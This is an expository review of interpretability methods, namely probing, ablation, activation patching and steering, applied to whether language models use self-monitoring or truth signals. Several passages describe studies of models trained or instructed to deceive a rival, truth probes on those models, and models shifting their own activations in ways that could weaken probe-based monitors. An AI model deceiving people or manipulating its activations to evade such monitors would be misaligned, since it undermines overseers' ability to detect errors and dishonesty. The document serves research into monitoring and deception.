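This does not prove that models monitor nothing. Activations probably vary little along a direction fitted to shuffled labels, and Ji-An and colleagues found that models report low-variance directions poorly. Models could be monitoring only directions that are prominent or meaningful, and the shuffled-label control would have removed both qualities at once. But for the most prominent direction, Singh and colleagues' probes matched the model using word embeddings alone, so these experiments show no clear case in which a model needed more than an ordinary reading of the sentence to make its report.

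Causal evidence can leave the same doubt. Singh and colleagues discuss another 2026 experiment, in which Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models predict how strongly each of two competing answers, such as Paris and Rome, dominated their activations. Injecting a vector for the false answer changed these predictions in the expected direction. But a probe given only the embeddings of two names from the question predicted the dominance of the true answer with 50 percent accuracy, compared with 46 percent for Llama 3 70B and 42 percent for guessing the most common label. The injected vector may only have changed how the model processed the names.

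Singh and colleagues suggest that evidence for a separate monitoring process would be that it can vary independently of the process it monitors. For example, two people can be equally accurate at a task even though one is much better at recognizing their own errors. Disrupting parts of the prefrontal cortex can also impair people's confidence judgments without impairing their performance. The corresponding finding in a language model would be an intervention that damages its estimates of its own reliability without changing its answers.

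### A monitor outside the model

A signal can be useful even if the model does not use it because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the user of a representation can be someone outside the system. For example, a security device could recognise a person by patterns in their brain activity, whatever role those patterns play in the brain. Researchers who attach a probe to a model to catch its mistakes are outside users in the same way.

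The larger Qwen models give a modest example. The 4-billion-parameter version got 82 of the 1,200 logic trials wrong, and Villuri and colleagues' probe gave the right verdict on 63 percent of those. The probe was also wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right, so trusting it instead of the model would have raised accuracy only from 93.2 to 95.0 percent. Moving the threshold did not help this model, so the gain depended on access to its activations.

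Whether or not the model monitors itself, a monitor of this kind has to outperform simpler methods such as reading the answer, and its signal has to stay reliable. Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to shift their activations along a chosen direction. The models could sometimes do so even when the researchers supplied the sentence, though the effect was much smaller than when the models wrote their own. The researchers therefore recommend that monitors rely on directions that models are less able to control.

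A model may also start using a signal that it did not use before. Baker and colleagues compare such states to a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound, which begins to guide their behaviour only once they learn the language. Developers could train a model to hedge when a probe's signal is high. If that worked, the model would now use the signal, but this would not show that it had used the signal before training.

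## Testing use by intervention, and how the tests mislead

Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal while the model runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The three main ways of doing this support different conclusions, and each can mislead.

### Ablation, patching and steering

*Ablation* removes something from the model's activations. Researchers can delete a probe's direction, as in one round of INLP, delete a subspace of many directions, or replace a whole activation with an average over many runs. If the model then does worse, its performance depended on something the edit removed.

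*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. Typically, researchers corrupt part of the input so that the model fails, then restore one activation from a normal run. If the model recovers, that activation was sufficient for the behaviour, given everything else in the corrupted run.

*Steering* pushes the activation along a direction *w*, scaled to length 1:

*h′ = h + αw*

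where *α* sets the size and sign of the push. A change in behaviour shows that later layers respond to the push.

When testing whether a model uses a self-monitoring signal, the choice of which behaviour to measure matters as much as the choice of edit. If researchers erase a signal that an answer is about to be wrong and the model then gets more questions wrong, the edit may have damaged its knowledge. Measuring whether the model still hedges, rechecks or corrects itself in the right places would be more informative.

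### Erasing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned ablation into a general test of use. They used INLP to remove six linguistic properties in turn from BERT's final activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it did so about 94 percent of the time. Because deleting many directions does damage regardless of what those directions encode, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

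| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
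| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy far above the roughly 59 percent that always guessing the most common class would achieve, but erasing the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage done by erasure (0.085). This is weak evidence, because with six properties a correlation must be about 0.89 or more to be statistically significant. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that a property can be easy to decode without the model needing it.

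Even that conclusion holds only for one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions.

The result for grammatical relations has a different problem. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing the same number at random was nearly as destructive. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy rose only to 73.8 percent, so the edit had removed more than grammatical relations.

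Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on three of the properties with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average activation of all other classes. It removed 41 directions for grammatical relations, whereas INLP made 779 projections in the new experiments. The table gives word accuracy in percent, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in parentheses.

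| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results don't show whether BERT uses those properties. With either newer method, targeted removal always did more damage. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers performance by roughly 7 to 15 points instead of the original 87. The true drop could be larger, since linear erasure can leave a nonlinear version of the property behind.

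Erasing random directions controls for general damage, but not for the loss of properties correlated with the target. Erasing "this answer will be wrong" would also remove much of what the activations encode about difficulty. If the model then hedged less on hard questions, comparison with random directions could not show whether it had lost a self-monitoring signal or only its representation of difficulty. Researchers would also need to erase difficulty alone and compare the results.

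### Deleting one direction can remove nothing

INLP can remove too much, but the more common practice of deleting only the probe's own direction can remove too little. *Refit the Probe* demonstrates this with a label *y* that an activation contains twice, *h = (y, y)*. Suppose the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves *(0, y)*, and the probe fails, but a new probe trained on the edited activations can read *y* perfectly from the second number. The effect on the model depends on which copy its later layers read:

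| Copy that later layers read | Effect of deleting the first copy | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First | The model fails | The model cannot do without *y* |
| Second | No change | The model does not use *y* |

The bottom row's conclusion is false because the model uses *y* throughout. The top row's conclusion goes beyond the evidence because *y* was still in the activation when the model failed.

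The paper found both patterns in small models trained on formal tasks. After the probe's direction was deleted, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced the model's task accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the label perfectly. On two other tasks, including parity (tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s), the deletion reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 percent, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model doesn't use the information the probe reads.

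The paper then ran INLP, up to a fixed number of directions, and measured the cost as

*relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)*

so a drop of 1 means that the model fell to chance. For these two tasks, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Random subspaces of the same size cost at most 0.039. Two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which the paper fine-tuned on parity, lost 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces.

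These results reverse the apparent finding of disuse, but the sizes of the drops in the pretrained models are uncertain because they varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. The erasure removed 256 of 768 dimensions and usually still left the label partly decodable, so the paper treats the drops as lower bounds. But Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that INLP also tends to remove unrelated information, which would make the drops too large. On the bracket task, removing 256 random directions also lowered Pythia's score by 0.418, so the result there is much weaker.

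One run did produce an interpretable null result. In a small Mamba model trained on parity, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the model still solved the task. So the model did not need a linearly readable version of the label at that layer, though it may have used a nonlinear one.

Two other problems can produce a misleading null:

- *The deleted direction may barely vary.* Researchers often rescale the numbers in an activation before training a probe. Converting the probe's direction back can give the most weight to numbers that hardly change. In the pretrained Mamba, the parity direction carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it changed almost nothing.
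- *The probe's best layer may be the wrong place to test.* On the bracket task, the probe for Mamba was most accurate at layer 23, where deleting its direction cost the model 0.7 percentage points. At layer 19, the same kind of deletion cost 46 points.

### A truth probe with an uninformative ablation

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, encountered the same problem with models that learned to deceive. In the study's game, the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be measuring either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

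In a Gemma 2 9B model trained by reward to play the game, a truth probe trained on ally cases scored an average of 0.006 on rival cases, but the same probe scored 0.994 as a predictor of the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of case identified the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth, because the bit was still decodable, though perhaps only as a copy of what the prompt stated.

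A self-monitoring probe has the same ambiguity whenever "this answer is wrong" coincides with another label in its training data. For the Qwen model that always answered YES, the other label was "this conclusion is invalid".

Jayabahu also compared models trained to deceive with models instructed to deceive. Deleting the truth direction did not change the behaviour of either kind, but this could not show whether they used the truth, because the truth bit could still be decoded after the deletion.

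Steering gave another reason not to assume that a model uses the direction an accurate probe finds. Jayabahu pushed an instructed model along two directions at layer 32 and measured how often it told a rival the truth when the secret bit was 1. This rate ranged from 0.365 to 0.524 with pushes along the more accurate truth probe's direction, and from 0.161 to 0.929 with pushes along the ally-only probe's direction. The direction that predicted the truth less accurately therefore had more influence on the answers. However, each push was the same in every case, so it may have favoured one answer without affecting any representation of the truth.

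### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

A probe's direction can combine features that affect the model's output with others that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two kinds using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model, under instructions to deceive, judged statements true or false.

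They ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's. The other measured how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both. They then removed features from three groups and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

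| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| 54 high in both rankings | 27 |
| 16 high in both rankings | 13 |
| 16 high only in the probe's ranking | 6 |
| 16 random features | 1 |

The fair comparison is between the groups of 16, where the shared features had about twice the effect of the probe-only ones. The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the rest, with flip rates of 12.2 percent for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only ones. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18 percent of the answers, so the direction did affect them.

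The probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as the shared features did. An edit can therefore have a large effect on a monitor's reading but little effect on the model's behaviour.

The evidence that the shared features represent truth is less clear. Among 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. Removing features that merely made the model more likely to write "True" could produce the same result. Tiwari and colleagues describe the effect as causal control over the output, not restored honesty.

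Their experiment also shows how an ablation can have a small effect because it removes too much. Removing 96 shared features flipped 31 percent of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10 percent. The other 30 features pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so also removing them partly cancelled the effect.

### An intervention that works through a dormant pathway

Successful interventions can also mislead. *Refit the Probe* cites *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which showed that patching a subspace can change a model's output as if a feature had changed, but do so through a normally dormant pathway.

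A two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number is 1 when a model's answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, but no later layer uses it. Suppose the second number is always 0 in normal use, but changing it in either direction would make later layers lower the model's confidence. Activations are then (1, 0) for right answers and (−1, 0) for wrong ones.

Now suppose researchers patch along the diagonal direction *(1, 1)/√2*, copying the component from a wrong answer's activation into a right answer's:

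*(1, 0) → (0, −1)*

The second number is now −1, so the model becomes less confident. In normal use, this number never tracks errors, and the number that does has no effect. The intervention therefore wrongly suggests that the researchers have found the direction through which the model registers its errors.

Patching the whole activation would expose the mistake. It would turn (1, 0) into (−1, 0), and the model's confidence would stay the same because the second number would still be 0. If patching a direction alone has a strong effect but patching the whole activation has none, the first patch has probably activated something that is normally dormant.

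### What steering can show

Steering carries a similar risk, because it may move activations to values they don't normally take. Li and colleagues steered along the direction of their "self-assessed capability" probe, which they trained on prompts with remarks about the model's ability. In Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 25 to 44 percent. They conclude that such directions carry causal information about the model's functional metacognitive states.

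The experiment does show that Qwen's later layers respond to a push along this direction. It does not show that the model uses the direction to assess itself on ordinary questions, which come with no remark about its ability. The contribution that a direction normally makes depends on two quantities:

*normal effect ≈ response per unit × normal variation*

Steering measures only how much the model responds per unit of change along the direction, so it can show a large effect even when the direction normally has little. Suppose each unit changes the model's preference for an answer by 2 points. Pushing by one unit then gives a steering effect of 2 points, but if the activation normally varies by only 0.01 units between questions, its normal effect is about 0.02 points.

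Steering a model in the intended direction also may not have the intended effect. Li and colleagues expected two models to answer more formally when steered towards "being evaluated", but the answers became more informal. Their main results also lack a comparison with equally strong steering in random directions, which would show how specific the effects are.

Failed steering is hard to interpret too. Steering along the direction for the audience's expertise had almost no effect on its own, and Li and colleagues conclude that models encode this information without using it. But when they steered the largest model along all six of their directions at once, the score for adapting to the audience changed more than any other score. The audience direction may therefore matter in combination with others, although the test used only 16 questions and one of the other five directions may have caused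 the change.

### A signal at the token after the answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, give the fullest causal test of a self-monitoring signal so far. Their main experiment used Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 trivia questions:

1. The model answered a question and rated its confidence in words.
2. In a new prompt, it saw the question and its answer, followed by a line break, and then had to say whether the answer was correct.
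3. It saw its verdict and gave a second answer.

The researchers trained a probe to predict the model's verdict from the activation at the line break. That activation could not reflect the request to check the answer, because an activation depends only on the text so far and the request came later.

The model approved 98 percent of its right answers but 68 percent of its wrong ones. At layer 30, the probe predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.986. A baseline that combined the model's stated confidence, the probability it gave its answer, and whether the answer was right reached 0.908. Among wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958 and the baseline 0.715. A classifier using only word counts and the lengths of the question and answer reached 0.564 on the full set.

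A probe at the same position also predicted which corrections would succeed, though much less accurately. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. The probe separated successful from failed changes with an AUROC of 0.614, while the behavioural baseline scored 0.475, slightly below chance.

Kumaran and colleagues also controlled for prior knowledge. They had the model answer each question 20 more times with random sampling and used the share of right answers to measure how reliably it knew the fact. Adding the line-break probe to a baseline that included this measure still improved predictions of whether the model would change its answer, from 0.919 to 0.958. The measure is imprecise, since 20 samples give a standard error of about 0.11 for a fact that the model recalls half the time, so some effect of prior knowledge may remain.

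They also argue that the signal is not a proxy for difficulty because the direction that predicts verdicts is almost perpendicular to the one that predicts prior knowledge (cosine similarity 0.007). But perpendicular directions can carry the same information, so the regression is better evidence. In the *(y, y)* example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of zero but always give identical scores.

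Kumaran and colleagues also gave the model wrong answers that another model had written, labelled as a candidate's answers. The model detected these more reliably than its own mistakes. A probe trained on the model's verdicts about its own answers predicted its verdicts on easily rejected outside answers with an AUROC of 0.84. This suggests that much of the signal concerns how well an answer fits a question, whoever wrote it.

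Kumaran and colleagues call the signal second-order because it is partly independent of the process that produced the answer, and can therefore indicate that the answer is wrong. This doesn't make it a higher-order representation of one of the model's own states. It may represent only that the answer does not fit the question, which is a relation between two pieces of text.

### Restoring and removing the signal

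Kumaran and colleagues ran interventions on 1,000 questions to test whether the model uses the activation at the line break. They measured error detection with *d′*, which compares how often the model approves right and wrong answers and is zero if the two rates are equal. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced *d′* from 1.17 to 0.09, because the model no longer had a particular answer to check.

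They then restored single activations from the normal run. Restoring the one at the line break at layer 30 raised *d′* to 0.89, which is a recovery of

*(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) = 0.74*

In a separate experiment, they replaced activations at one position at a time with an average, leaving the rest of the run intact.

| Position | Best recovery when restored | Effect when ablated alone |
|---|---|---|
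| Last token of the answer | About 100% (layer 15) | *d′* falls to −0.21 (layer 22) |
| Line break | 74% (layer 30) | Almost none |
| One or nine tokens after the line break | None | Almost none |
| Last token of the prompt | About 107% (layer 35) | *d′* falls to 0 (layers 40 to 60) |

The recovery is good evidence that later layers can use the information at the line break. It does not isolate the signal the probe found, because the researchers restored the whole activation, which could also have restored the identity of the answer and let the model evaluate it afresh. Restoring only the component along the probe's direction would test that signal more directly, provided researchers also checked for a dormant pathway.

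Kumaran and colleagues found that ablating the line break had a large effect on *d′* only when the last token of the answer was also ablated. Ablating the line break alone changed *d′* by at most 0.062 at any layer. At layer 27, ablating the answer token alone reduced *d′* to 0.82, and ablating both reduced it to 0.31. Testing the line break alone would therefore have suggested, misleadingly, that the model ignores the activation there.

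That pattern fits redundancy. Suppose two positions hold copies of a signal, *s₁* and *s₂*, and later layers use whichever is stronger:

*signal used = max(s₁, s₂)*

When a model holds copies of the same signal at two positions, removing either copy changes nothing because the other remains. Removing both eliminates the signal, and restoring either one brings it back. A test that ablated one position at a time would make each copy appear unnecessary, even though the model depends on the signal.

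The line break and the answer token are probably not exact copies, because the answer token also holds part of the answer itself. Ablating both did extra damage only in layers 25 to 29. This effect was gone by layer 30, where restoring the line break worked best, presumably because the information had already reached other positions.

Probes could predict the verdict from the positions one and nine tokens after the line break, but restoring either position brought back no error detection at any layer. Restoring a redundant copy like the one in the formula should have brought back some. The activations at these two positions therefore seem to have no effect on error detection, at least for this task. Only the patching result distinguishes them from the line break, since ablating any of the three positions alone had almost no effect.

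Even null results from both tests don't completely rule out use. Suppose a model acts on a signal only when at least two of three positions agree. Removing one copy leaves two, so behaviour stays the same. Restoring only one copy in a corrupted run doesn't bring the behaviour back. Researchers would have to edit positions in pairs to detect this, and 20 positions make 190 pairs at each layer.
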